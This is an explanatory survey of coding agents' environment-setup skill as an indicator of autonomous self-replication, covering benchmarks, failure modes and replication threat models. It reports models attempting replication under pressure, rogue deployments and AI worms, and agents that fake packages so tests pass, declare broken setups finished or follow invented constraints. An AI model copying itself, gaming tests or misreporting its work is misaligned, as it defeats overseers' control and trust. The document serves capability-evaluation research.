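# Environment setup skill in coding agents as an indicator of autonomous replication ability

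## What environment setup is, and why copying an AI model requires it

Environment setup means preparing a computer to run a particular program. The environment is everything the program relies on besides its own code: the operating system, packages and libraries, the drivers that let software use the hardware, settings, and any services that must already be running, such as a database. People have long done this work by hand, but coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files in a loop, increasingly do it for them. This matters to AI safety because an AI system that copied itself to another machine would have to set up an environment there too.

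### A failed installation

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Python NumPy 2.0 incompatibilities* (2024), a user describes trying to run AlleleAnalyzer, a gene-editing tool from a 2019 paper. The tool came with a list of ten dependencies, which are other pieces of software it needs, often in particular versions. Python's installer does not supply one of them, and another was listed under the wrong name, but the user quickly fixed both problems. The program then stopped with an error about the size of a data type in NumPy, the library Python programs usually use for numerical work, and the same error came back whatever the user tried.

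The user first guessed that too much had changed since 2019 and tried an older version of Python, which did not help. The actual cause, found after hours of searching, was that the list allowed any version of NumPy from 1.13.3 upwards. This was harmless in 2019, but after NumPy 2.0 came out in June 2024, the same line installed version 2.0.1, which did not work with the other packages. Asking for version 1.23 or 1.26 instead fixed the problem.

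NumPy's *Troubleshooting* page explains that some Python packages contain compiled code with NumPy's memory layout built in. A package built for NumPy 1 may require a 96-byte object where the installed version has an 88-byte one. The page advises reading the error trace backwards to the first line outside NumPy, which identifies the incompatible package. Upgrading that package is usually the best repair, but if no compatible version exists, the user has to keep NumPy below version 2. Either repair takes about one line, and nearly all the effort goes into working out what that line should be.

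Other failures call for much the same routine. A system library or graphics driver may be missing, or the database may not be running. A person reads the error, guesses the cause, changes one thing and runs the program again.

The AlleleAnalyzer user finished by saving the working setup in Docker, a tool for running containers. Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation with its own files and libraries. It starts from an image, an unchanging package of everything the program needs, which people build from a text recipe called a Dockerfile. Anyone with Docker can run the saved image and skip the hours of searching. Containers still require some setup on the machine they run on. They share its kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware), so the machine needs the right graphics driver.

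The difficulty of environment setup varies greatly between programs. *SetupX* (2026) assembled 100 Python projects and used a trial run by an agent to classify 44 as easy, 37 as medium and 19 as hard. A project called lark was easy because it has very few dependencies. One called acme was hard because it involves TensorFlow and JAX, two machine-learning libraries whose versions have to match strictly, and the agent failed on it even after several retries. This is only one example, but it suggests that setup may be hard for the kind of machine-learning software a copied model would need.

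### How an agent does the same work

A language model only produces text, so it cannot install anything by itself. A program called the harness connects it to tools, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the usual shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model a goal and a description of the available actions. The model writes out the next action, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text that the model sees, and calls the model again. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model in this way. Many writers call the harness a "scaffold" or "scaffolding", and confusion over the terms prompted a glossary, Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

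This loop suits setup work rather well. The AlleleAnalyzer user was already following it when they ran something, read the error, made a change and ran it again. Setup also comes before nearly everything else a coding agent might do with a project. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents deploy research code, treats setup as a continuing bottleneck because software versions change and dependencies range from Python packages to graphics drivers.

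### What a working copy of a model needs

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND calls them an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A model's weights cannot be used without code that matches its structure. Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model* describes the usual loading procedure, in which code builds a model filled with random numbers, reads the trained weights from disk, and replaces the random numbers with them. 80,000 Hours' interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* notes that thieves may need to know the exact architecture and cannot always infer it from the weights. This is rarely an obstacle with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer normally publishes the architecture too.

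Before a copied agent can act, its new machine needs enough memory, an inference server, a harness, instructions and a network connection.

The first requirement is a machine with enough memory, because skill with software can't make up for too little. As a rule of thumb, according to CoreWeave, which rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models), each billion parameters, or individual weights, takes 2 GB of GPU memory when stored at 16 bits per parameter, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. The lower settings usually cause only a minor loss of accuracy. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters therefore take 54 GB at 16 bits and fit on a single 80 GB data-centre GPU. Those of a model with 122 billion would take 244 GB, more than two such GPUs can hold. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language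 Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, nonetheless ran a model of that size on two, because its weights took up only about 119 GB, or roughly 8 bits per parameter. The storage format therefore partly determines which machines could host a copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with only 9 billion parameters got inference (the running of a trained model) working on eight of the nine hardware types they tried.

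The inference server is the software that loads the weights into memory and answers requests with the model's output. A common one is vLLM. According to its *Quickstart*, vLLM needs Linux, Python 3.10 to 3.13, and, on Nvidia hardware, a build that suits the installed driver for CUDA, the system through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's chips need a different build, with its own requirements for Python and for a basic system library. After installation, a single command starts the server. As with AlleleAnalyzer, the problem is to satisfy the permitted version ranges and match compiled code to the system it runs on. On an ordinary Nvidia machine, the installer can inspect the driver and select the right build automatically, so unusual machines are probably a better test of skill.

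A running server only returns text. To do anything with that text, the copy needs a harness and instructions, usually in a prompt. Air and colleagues therefore count the weights, harness and prompt as parts of a copy. The network connection brings the files to the machine and lets the agent reach anything beyond it, but the model itself can run without one. In Air and colleagues' study, the copies had no outside dependencies once the transfer was complete.

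Very little on this list is specific to replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) includes a setup guide for an agent system that reads like any other software manual. The steps are to transfer the project folder, install the required packages, check that the weights are complete, and start the server.

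### Being able to replicate, and being inclined to

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing power and starts working copies of itself on it without human help. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a broader idea. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), which introduced tests for ARA, divides it into four parts: making money, turning money or other resources into computing power, installing and improving itself on new systems, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another.

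They deliberately left out the theft of weights, so a system can meet their threshold without being able to escape its developer. They wanted the threshold to remain useful after a leak, when the weights may be readily available. This makes installation more central, because even an open-weight model, which nobody needs to steal, still has to be set up and run. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, does include theft in its breakdown of replication, alongside obtaining resources, getting copies running on new computers, and persisting there. Setup skill matters mostly for getting copies running, and arguably for persistence too, since a long-lived copy needs services that restart after a failure.

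All of these are capabilities, because they concern whether a system could replicate if it tried. Propensity is whether it tends to try. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only capability, so when a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would plan the task, and let the run continue. A setup score also measures only capability, since an agent that installs vLLM on request has given no evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

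A model's capability to replicate and its propensity to do so can change separately. Air and colleagues cite figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which measured replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 while the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models attempted to replicate when researchers gave them access to a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. Propensity seems to depend heavily on the situation, so the absence of attempts in one set of tests is only limited evidence that models won't make them in another.

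These distinctions matter in three threat models. An AI agent might, on its own initiative, spread copies of itself to machines outside its developer's control. It might also start unauthorised copies on the developer's own computers, the "rogue deployment" that 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses. Or a person might deliberately launch a self-spreading agent, called an AI worm, in which case the model's own propensity matters much less because the person supplies the motive.

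### The indicator question

It would be convenient if skill at ordinary setup work were a good indicator of the ability to replicate, because developers already run setup tests for commercial reasons, and these tests don't need the isolation and caution that a live replication experiment does. Kinniment and colleagues included a setup test in their original suite. The agent had to install GPT-J, an open model, on a rented server.

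The argument for using setup skill as an indicator is that setting up an environment and copying a model require overlapping skills. An agent that cannot reconcile NumPy with a package built for an older version will probably struggle to bring up an inference server on an unfamiliar machine. By this reasoning, a low setup score is fairly reassuring, but a high one is much weaker evidence of danger, because setup skill does not provide money, machines or weights. However, an agent with mediocre setup skills might still manage perfectly well if the environment were already built. A person launching a worm could build it beforehand and ship it as a container, and a developer's own servers presumably already have a working one.

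A test's usefulness also depends a lot on how it decides that setup has succeeded. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, EnvBench, for relying on static analysis of the code and on exit codes, the numbers commands return to show whether they finished without an error. Neither shows that the project runs. *DeployBench* is stricter and counts a task as solved only if the finished environment can execute a particular experiment from the paper. This is much closer to what replication requires, because the copied model has to produce answers. Even a strict test may give only a pass or a fail, and *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) objects that this obscures where and why setup went wrong. That matters to an evaluator because an agent that completes every step except the last is far closer to a working copy than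 one that cannot understand the first error message, though both score zero.

A harder problem is that setup scores and replication scores might rise together simply because models are getting better at everything. An evaluator would then learn nothing from the setup score that they couldn't learn from any other benchmark, or from the model's release date. Kinniment and colleagues had a related worry, and chose tasks with varied obstacles so that an improvement in one ability would not raise all their measurements at once. To be useful, a setup score would have to differ among models of similar general ability, and the models with higher scores would have to be better at replicating. The differences would also have to last as models improve. Developers have a strong incentive to raise these scores, because installing software is a large part of what customers want from a coding agent. Once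 all the leading models score near the maximum, an evaluator can no longer use the score to determine which of them could replicate.

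## Turning a code repository into a running program

A repository is the folder that holds a project's source code, documentation and the files that describe how to build and test it. Most research on environment setup is about repositories, probably because thousands are public and most come with tests that can be run automatically. The agent starts with the repository and a nearly empty container, and has to get the project working in the container.

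### The setup loop

Tablib, a Python library for handling tables of data, is a fairly ordinary case. Its README contains no installation instructions. The information is in a configuration file, pyproject.toml, which lists the dependencies, requires Python 3.9 or later, and defines optional extras for particular file formats. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) reports how three systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, tried to install tablib. The first, which could run commands as it worked, read the configuration file, picked a suitable Python version and installed the library with all its extras. The second wrote a complete installation script in a single reply, and the script ran without errors but missed the optional dependencies. The third explored the documentation before writing its script, chose Python 3.8.18, which is too old, and failed.

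The successful agent followed the same loop as most setup agents. These agents read the documentation and configuration files, then choose a base system (usually Linux) and a version of the programming language. They install the packages, resolve version conflicts, and build the project if the language needs compiling. Then they run the tests, or at least check that they load, and use any error message to revise an earlier choice.

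Agents do much better when they read the right files. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), a setup agent got 44 repositories working, but only 33 when limited to the files that tell an automated testing service how to build the project, and 15 when limited to ordinary text files. The testing files are presumably more reliable because developers notice quickly when the testing service breaks, whereas a README can be wrong for years.

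Choosing the wrong language version may cause no trouble until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up DataHub, a project that combines Java, Python and a web front end. The agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The installation succeeded, but Node 17's newer encryption library lacks an old hashing method that the front end needed. The error appeared seven commands later, when the agent checked the front end.

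Revising an environment is also harder than revising a text, because a failed installation can leave half-installed packages. Repo2Run, a setup agent that Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it and restores the snapshot if the command fails. This doesn't help in the DataHub case, because the faulty command succeeded. Li and colleagues' harness instead groups commands into blocks, such as system packages, language version and project dependencies, and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its own checks. If a later error seems to come from an earlier block, the harness returns to the checkpoint before that block and redoes only the work from that point on.

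Most of these systems also record the successful commands as a script or Dockerfile, which they then run in a fresh container to check that the setup can be repeated. When Li and colleagues stopped their harness from writing repairs back into the script, its success rate fell from 90.7% to 25.9%, even though the repaired containers themselves passed. A copied AI model that needed only one working machine could do without the script, so the benchmarks require more than replication does on this point, though a model spreading to many similar machines would benefit from a script.

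Most of what these agents achieve seems to come from being able to retry. In figures that Li and colleagues collected, Repo2Run succeeded on 22.1% of repositories with a single attempt at the whole setup and 86.0% with its full loop, and another system, ExecutionAgent, went from 10.0% to 66.0%. But an agent can also keep retrying without making progress. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed to set up the monitoring program Prometheus. It kept switching between reinstalling the Go language, rebuilding, changing download settings and clearing locks, and many of its attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download. Its difficulty was in diagnosing the problem, a skill that studies such as *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* examine separately.

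### Choosing versions that fit together

Most programming languages have a package manager, a program that downloads packages and works out which versions to install. Choosing the versions is a constraint problem. Each package is a variable, its published versions are the possible values, and each requirement rules out some combinations. A solution is a choice of one version of every package that meets all the requirements.

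Suppose a program needs two packages, plot and store, which both rely on a third called core. The published versions are as follows:

- plot 2.0 requires core 2.0 or later
- plot 1.4 requires core 1.0 or later
- store 3.1 requires a version of core below 2.0
- core exists in versions 1.8 and 2.1

An ordinary Python environment can hold only one version of core. The package manager usually tries newer versions first, so it starts with plot 2.0 and store 3.1. These require a version *c* of core with both *c* ≥ 2.0 and *c* < 2.0, which is impossible. The package manager then tries plot 1.4 instead, which changes the condition to 1.0 ≤ *c* < 2.0. Core 1.8 meets it, so the solution is plot 1.4, store 3.1 and core 1.8.

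Now suppose the program uses a feature that exists only in plot 2.0. No combination of versions meets every requirement, so the package manager stops with an error. To continue, the agent has to change the constraints. It could look for another release of store that accepts the newer core, ignore one of the requirements and test whether the program works anyway, or run the two packages in separate environments. Li and colleagues found a real case in a banking project whose files listed conflicting version requirements for Flask, a web framework, including one for exactly version 2.0.1.

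A person can choose compatible versions of three packages by hand. Thirty packages with ten versions each allow 10³⁰ combinations, so package managers abandon a partial selection as soon as it breaks a requirement, and even then the search can be slow. The package manager does this search, so the agent's job is mostly to give it the right requirements, because the stated ones are often wrong or incomplete. The AlleleAnalyzer installation failed because the project's list allowed a version of NumPy that did not work. A package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. Python code that imports "docx" may need a package called python-docx, and *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows Repo2Run installing the wrong package for this reason. There are also requirements that the package manager can't handle at all. In one of Li and colleagues'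 cases, a Python audio package installed correctly but could not find the system's audio library.

Dependency conflicts are less common than missing dependencies. Li and colleagues classified 904 failure records from their own system and attributed 17.5% to conflicts and 45.6% to missing or incomplete dependencies.

### Four benchmarks and their 2025 scores

EnvBench is the largest of the main benchmarks, with 994 repositories, 329 in Python and 665 in Java or Kotlin. Eliseeva and colleagues chose active projects with at least 1,000 commits and ten contributors. They then wrote two simple scripts that install a project in the obvious way, and removed every project the scripts could set up. A Python environment passes if the agent's script finishes without an error and pyright, a tool that analyses code without running it, finds no imports from missing packages. A Java or Kotlin project must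 compile. *EnvAgent* (2026) also uses the name *EnvBench*, for an unrelated set of 54 repositories.

The best agent, which used GPT-4o and could run shell commands, set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the JVM ones. These rates understate its ability because they exclude the easy projects, the 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 JVM projects that the simple scripts had already set up. If the agent could also have set up those projects, its success rates would have been about 21% and 52%.

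The Python check was also too strict. Two of the researchers, both experienced Python developers, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 of the projects, and only 66.7% passed. Some of the code referred to obsolete modules, and pyright cannot follow imports that are determined at runtime. The best automatic method still did much worse, passing on 10% of the same projects. Researchers can also use an automatic check like this as the reward when training a model on setup, as in *Advancing Environment Setup LLMs through Online Reinforcement Learning*.

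*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) starts an agent on a bare Linux system and gives it one of 93 tasks, each with a written description and a one-line command that checks the result. Of these tasks, 54 involve setting up a repository. GitHub's *Setup Bench* page lists another 15 that involve databases and 8 that involve background services, which leaves 16 for dependency conflicts. OpenHands, a general coding agent, succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Because there are only 15 database tasks, the second range represents three to eight successes.

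Arora and colleagues identified three recurring types of failure:

- **Incomplete tooling.** The agent did not install all the tools that a developer would need to work on the project.
- **Invented constraints.** It followed requirements that the task did not contain.
- **Changes that did not persist.** It altered the environment in ways that did not last, for instance through a setting that disappears when the shell session closes, so whoever used the machine next found it not working.

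They also judged 38% to 89% of the agent's actions unnecessary compared with what an ideal human would do. For a copied model, unnecessary actions would mostly waste time. Changes that do not persist seem more serious, since a copy that depended on one might not run again after a restart.

Repo2Run has its own benchmark of 420 Python repositories. An environment passes if pytest, the usual Python testing tool, can load the test files and list their tests, which do not have to run or pass. Using GPT-4o, Repo2Run built passing environments for 86.0% of the repositories, and SWE-agent, a general coding agent, did so for 9.0%. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports a 6.0% pass rate for pipreqs, a tool that only reads the code and guesses which packages it needs.

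*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages and requires more of the agent. It has 334 software issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. The agent receives the repository, a description of the issue and the correct fix. It has to build a container and write a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. The best of ten models, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded 37.7% of the time, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 35.5%.

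Writing such a test is a separate skill from setup, so the overall success rate understates how often the agents built an environment. On average, 36.1% of runs failed because the container image did not build, 18.1% because the agent produced no usable test script, and 12.7% because the test passed even on the unfixed code. The image therefore built in roughly 64% of runs, about twice the share that succeeded overall. Models that reason at length before answering wrote better tests but had more failed builds, which suggests that careful reasoning does not make up for not observing what happens on the machine.

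The programming language mattered more than which leading model was used. Agents averaged 54.5% on Go, where projects declare their dependencies in a standard way and need few system libraries. No model exceeded 19% on C++ or 15% on Java. This matters somewhat for copied models, because the inference servers they run on contain a lot of compiled code, although people normally install these servers prebuilt.

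### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved a lot since then. Li and colleagues' harness, using GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, solved 90.7% of SetupBench's repository tasks and 94.0% of Repo2Run's benchmark. The average SetupBench task took 21 minutes and cost about $0.30. Stronger models have come out since March, so the best current agents probably do better.

However, these figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In single rounds, the harness solved 68.5% to 75.9% of the SetupBench tasks and 75.2% to 86.0% of Repo2Run's. Of the 54 SetupBench tasks, it solved 25 every time, 5 never, and the remaining 24 only some of the time, partly by luck. For replication, the single-round rates matter more if an agent has only brief access to a single server, and the three-attempt rates matter more if it has plenty of time or many candidate machines.

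Pan and colleagues provide the best comparison between systems, because they gave every agent the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, and the same limits of 100 model calls and two hours per repository. Their own system, Graph2Env, keeps a graph of what the project requires. The nodes include imports, packages, system libraries and services, and an arrow from one node to another means the first needs the second. Graph2Env marks each requirement as satisfied or missing where it has the evidence, and turns the graph into an installation script that puts prerequisites first. It runs the script, updates the graph after each error, and finishes only when the script works in a fresh container.

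The benchmark consists of 200 Python repositories, and Pan and colleagues favoured ones that an agent could not configure within ten steps. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, set up each repository beforehand to count its tests. Without this count, an agent that loaded only half the tests would be scored on that half alone. The table gives the share of repositories in which all the tests loaded, and the average share of a repository's tests that passed.

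| System | Type | Tests load | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| pipreqs | reads the code only, uses no model | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Repo2Run | setup agent | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| RAT | setup agent | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| SWE-agent | general coding agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| SetupX | setup agent | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | general coding agent | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| Graph2Env | setup agent | 81.0% | 59.3% |

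Repo2Run's score here is half the 86.0% it reached on its own benchmark under much the same criterion. The two figures can't be compared directly, because these repositories are harder and the model is different, but a single percentage means little without the list of projects it was measured on.

The harness also makes a large difference. All the agents in the table use the same model, but their scores range from 42.5% to 81.0%. When Pan and colleagues gave SWE-agent their initial graph and script, its score rose from 50.0% to 62.0%. When Li and colleagues removed parts of their harness, GPT-5.4's success rate varied between 25.9% and 90.7%. By contrast, replacing a cheap model with Claude Opus 4.6 did not change the *SetupX* system's score of 92% on its own benchmark. An evaluator who uses a mediocre harness could therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

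The ranking of systems is less reliable than it might appear from the table. *SetupX* reported a 92% success rate against 73% for Claude Code, while Pan and colleagues found Claude Code ahead by 19 points. The two studies used different projects, models and criteria. In both, the researchers' own system came first, as it did in Li and colleagues' study. Claude Code was not built specifically for setup, and its strong result is probably more trustworthy than any winner's margin because Pan and colleagues had no reason to favour it.

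Difficult projects remain a problem. Graph2Env got the tests to load in 93.5% of the easy repositories and 69.8% of the hard ones, while Claude Code managed 87.1% and 51.2%. Graph2Env ran out of time or steps in 16 of its 38 failures, mostly on machine-learning and multi-service projects, whose packages are large and slow to install.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

The weakest sign of success is that the installation script finished without an error. In Eliseeva and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4o agent's scripts did so for 94.2% of the Python projects, but only 6.69% had no missing imports. An installer finishes without an error when it has installed everything on its list, even if the list is incomplete.

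Checking the imports with pyright catches many of these omissions, but pyright only looks for a package without running it. When *SetupX* re-tested EnvBench's own setup tool with a newer model, 90% of the repositories passed the pyright check, but only 38% passed when a verifying agent tried the imports inside the container. A package can be present and still fail on import because a system library is missing or another package has the wrong version. AlleleAnalyzer's first environment would presumably have passed the check, since NumPy was there. The check also errs in the other direction, failing a third of the environments that experts had built by hand.

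A successful build is stronger evidence for compiled languages, because the compiler has to find every library that the code refers to. It doesn't show that the program will find its database when it starts. Loading the tests has the same limitation, which explains much of the gap between the two columns of the table. In the environments that Graph2Env built successfully, 55.6% of the failing tests stopped with an error that usually meant a required service, such as a database, was not running. Another 21.9% stopped with an error that Pan and colleagues trace to missing settings. The two columns can't be compared directly, though, because one counts repositories and the other averages over tests. pipreqs can therefore score higher on the second, since some tests may pass in a repository where others fail to load.

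Evaluators cannot always judge an environment by whether the tests pass. A test can fail because the project itself has a bug, which gives a perfect environment a low score. Tests can also pass in an environment that does not work. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. Running in SetupX with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs where no rule forbade it, and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt did forbid it. The tests then passed, and SetupX mostly recorded a success.

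A fake package would be no use to an agent trying to copy itself, since the copy has to load real weights and produce real answers. Scores based on tests could therefore overstate the relevant ability. SetupBench's database and service tasks are probably the closest of these to starting an inference server, because the agent has to leave something running that responds. Li and colleagues left them out of their 2026 experiments, so the 90.7% covers only repositories. *FDE-Bench* (2026) similarly distinguishes most setup benchmarks, which aim for a working developer environment, from deployment, where services also have to connect to one another and report their own health.

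## Finding the cause of a failed setup and checking the repair

Setup agents succeed largely because they can recover from errors. In *EnvPilot*'s tests, Installamatic, which writes a whole setup script without seeing how it runs, did not set up a single project. Agents that could react to errors each set up at least a fifth of the projects they tried, even with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Careful planning can't remove the need for recovery, because the agent gets little reliable feedback until late. Li and colleagues point out that a package manager can only report whether a package installed. It can't check whether the version suits the project or will conflict with a package installed later. These mistakes show up only when the whole project has to build and run, which may be many commands after the faulty one.

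Undoing failed commands, as Repo2Run does, improved results by only 3.1%, according to Li and colleagues. Diagnosis seems to matter more. In *EvoConfig*, Guo, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave their setup agent a second agent that reads the output of each command, labels it a success, a failure or a potential risk, and suggests repairs. The setup agent succeeded on 83 of 100 Python projects with this help and 75 without it. It was also slower without the second agent, apparently because it kept trying repairs that did not work.

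### One failure, from error message to repair

*EnvPilot* describes two attempts to set up Nuxt, a JavaScript framework for building websites, and run its tests. The first agent had no record of earlier setups. When it tried to install the project's dependencies, it found that Node was missing. It installed Node with the operating system's package manager and got version 12, but Nuxt needs version 20. The tests then stopped because a module was missing.

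The agent took this message literally. It force-reinstalled all the dependencies and, when that failed, reset the project's code to its original state. Neither step could have worked, because the module was missing only because the agent had never built it. Nuxt's repository contains several packages that use one another, and they have to be built before the tests can import them. The agent kept repeating generic repairs and eventually failed.

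The second agent could look up notes from earlier setups of other projects. It installed Node 20 with a version manager and built the packages before running the tests. A new error appeared because the tests control a web browser and the browser's files were missing. The agent installed them with one command, and the tests ran.

Both agents could run the same commands, but they differed in their ability to link the symptom to a cause. This is hard because one error message can have several causes. *SetupX* notes that Python's error for a missing module may mean that either a Python package or a system library is missing. Reinstalling the package fixes only the first problem.

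Rerunning the failed command is not quite enough to check a repair, because earlier attempts leave behind cached packages, changed directories and temporary settings, any of which might be the real reason the command now works. Li and colleagues' harness accepts a repair only if the corrected group of commands also succeeds from the last clean checkpoint.

In the best of three full test runs, EnvPilot's agent failed on a Nuxt project even though it had good notes. The agent had installed the right package manager but never loaded the setting that lets the shell find it.

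### Which step agents get wrong

*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* introduced EnConda-Bench, which scores an agent's diagnosis and proposed repair as well as the final result. The benchmark is based on 323 repositories whose READMEs gave correct installation instructions. Two language models edited each README to introduce two errors, changing as few lines as possible, and recorded each error's type, a description and the right fix. The six types are dependency errors, wrong commands, wrong file paths, steps in the wrong order, incompatible versions, and other errors. One altered README, for instance, gives "bob build" as the build command for a project that uses GNU Make.

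An injected error is useful only if it breaks the setup. To check this, the designers had a fairly weak model, GPT-4.1-mini, turn each README into a script without correcting anything, and discarded errors that did not stop the script from working. They avoided stronger models because these might have repaired the errors unprompted. After further filtering, 1,230 READMEs remained. The designers then split and merged these to produce 4,201 READMEs containing 9,471 errors. Most have one or two errors, though some have ten or more.

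The agent receives the repository, a basic container and the faulty README. It has to list each error with its type, a description and a suggested fix, and then write a setup script. The benchmark compares the error types with the recorded ones, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the descriptions and fixes. The script passes if it builds the environment and the tests run properly. The final pass rate measures planning and execution together, so planning has no separate score.

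These are Claude 4 Sonnet's results, in per cent. The score for error types is F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the agent reported.

| Harness | Error types (F1) | Descriptions correct | Fixes correct | Environment works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 45.1 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| SWE-agent | 58.2 | 52.4 | 34.5 | 9.4 |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 10.6 |
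| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 22.9 |

The largest drop comes at the end, between suggesting a correct fix and producing a working environment. The benchmark's designers conclude that agents struggle to act effectively on what they have understood. The designers found that some agents named the right command but left it out of the script, and others introduced new faults while editing.

However, part of this drop may arise because the first three scores are for individual errors, while the last is for whole READMEs, and an agent usually has to fix every error in a README to pass. If an agent fixes 47.3% of errors, and one success doesn't affect the next, it will fix both errors in a two-error README about 22% of the time, which is almost exactly Repo2Run's pass rate. READMEs with a single error should pass more often than this, so some of the drop could still come from real failures of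 execution, but probably less than the table suggests.

The step from describing an error to fixing it is a fairer comparison, since both scores concern individual errors. OpenHands's score drops 18 points between the two, while Repo2Run's drops only 5, even though Repo2Run's descriptions are slightly worse. This may be because Repo2Run's harness was made for setup, unlike those of general coding agents. Guo and colleagues' diagnostic agent also helps with finding fixes. With DeepSeek-V3, their system suggested correct fixes for 45.9% of errors, compared with 41.2% for Repo2Run. On a sample of the benchmark, removing the diagnostic agent reduced the share of errors with correct fixes to 41.0%.

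False alarms are a problem too. Without a harness, GPT-4.1 identified 90.6% of the error types present, but only 33.4% of those it reported were real. A false alarm does little harm on a written list, but in a real setup it could lead the agent to change something that already worked. Agents did relatively well on wrong commands and worse on wrong file paths, which they can't recognise without knowing the repository.

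All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would presumably score much higher. The task is also easier than real diagnosis in one respect, because the prompt lists the kinds of error to look for and the errors are all in one document.

### Remembering earlier repairs

Human engineers get faster at setup partly because they have seen the same errors before. Most setup agents start every project from scratch, but SetupX and EnvPilot keep a memory of past repairs.

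Each entry in SetupX's memory contains signs of the problem, advice in plain language, commands to try, and a record of how often the entry has helped. One entry, on version conflicts in the Python package manager Poetry, includes phrases from the error message and a warning not to bypass Poetry by installing packages separately. SetupX had retrieved it 63 times, with 37 successes and 15 failures. When the setup agent has a problem, a second agent finds ten similar entries, favouring those with good records, and picks the best three. The setup agent saves a snapshot, then adapts the advice to the project and tries it. If the problem began several repairs ago, the agent can return to a snapshot from before those repairs.

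SetupX succeeded on 82 of the 100 Python projects in its benchmark without the memory and 92 with it. The memory held 600 entries from other projects, since its designers had removed everything learned from the 100 being tested. When they added 1,770 misleading entries, the success rate fell to 88%. It fell further to 81%, about the same as with no memory, when SetupX took the three most similar entries instead of having a model choose among ten.

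EnvPilot's entries are simpler, each with a problem, an explanation and a command. In one, a Rust project fails because a shared library is missing, the explanation identifies the package that supplies it, and the command installs that package. DeepSeek-R1 extracted 667 such entries from 781 records of earlier setup attempts, including failed ones. EnvPilot also searches its memory before anything goes wrong. It reads the project's files, uses a model to predict likely problems, and gives the agent the ten most relevant entries.

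*EnvPilot* tested this on 112 tasks in nine programming languages, none of them from repositories used to build the memory. A task counted as solved if the project's tests ran to completion, whether or not they passed. The median success rate over three runs was 62.5% without the memory and 75.0% with it. The worst run with the memory (69.6%) beat the best run without it (64.3%), so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. SetupX's gain of ten projects is less certain, because it comes from single runs, and EnvPilot's results varied by eight points between runs with identical settings.

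Giving the agent twenty memory entries instead of ten reduced EnvPilot's success rate to 71.4%. In C and C++ projects, the agent solved 17 of 25 tasks without memory and 15 with it. This difference could easily be chance, but *EnvPilot* suggests that build tools in these languages vary so much that advice from one project is easy to misapply in another. Removing either the explanation or the command from the entries lowered the success rate to 67.0%.

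The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, benefited most. Its success rate rose from 24.1% with SWE-agent, the harness on which EnvPilot is based, to 46.4% with EnvPilot. This may matter for replication, because a modest machine can run only a small model, and a few hundred short notes take up almost no space. Copies of a model could also pass such notes to one another. Setup skill therefore depends partly on the files copied along with a model, and an evaluator who tests the model without them may underestimate that skill.

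### When a finished setup does not work

False success, in which an agent declares a setup finished although the program does not do its job, seems to be common. Matter cites *DeployBench*'s finding that 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped too early, after checks that did not cover the required task. In an example from *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) that is close to replication, an agent reported that nano-vllm, a program for running language models, was ready to use, but the first test failed because a piece of compiled GPU code was missing. *SetupX* compared three specialised setup tools' own signs of success with the results of an independent check and found gaps of 23 to 52 percentage points.

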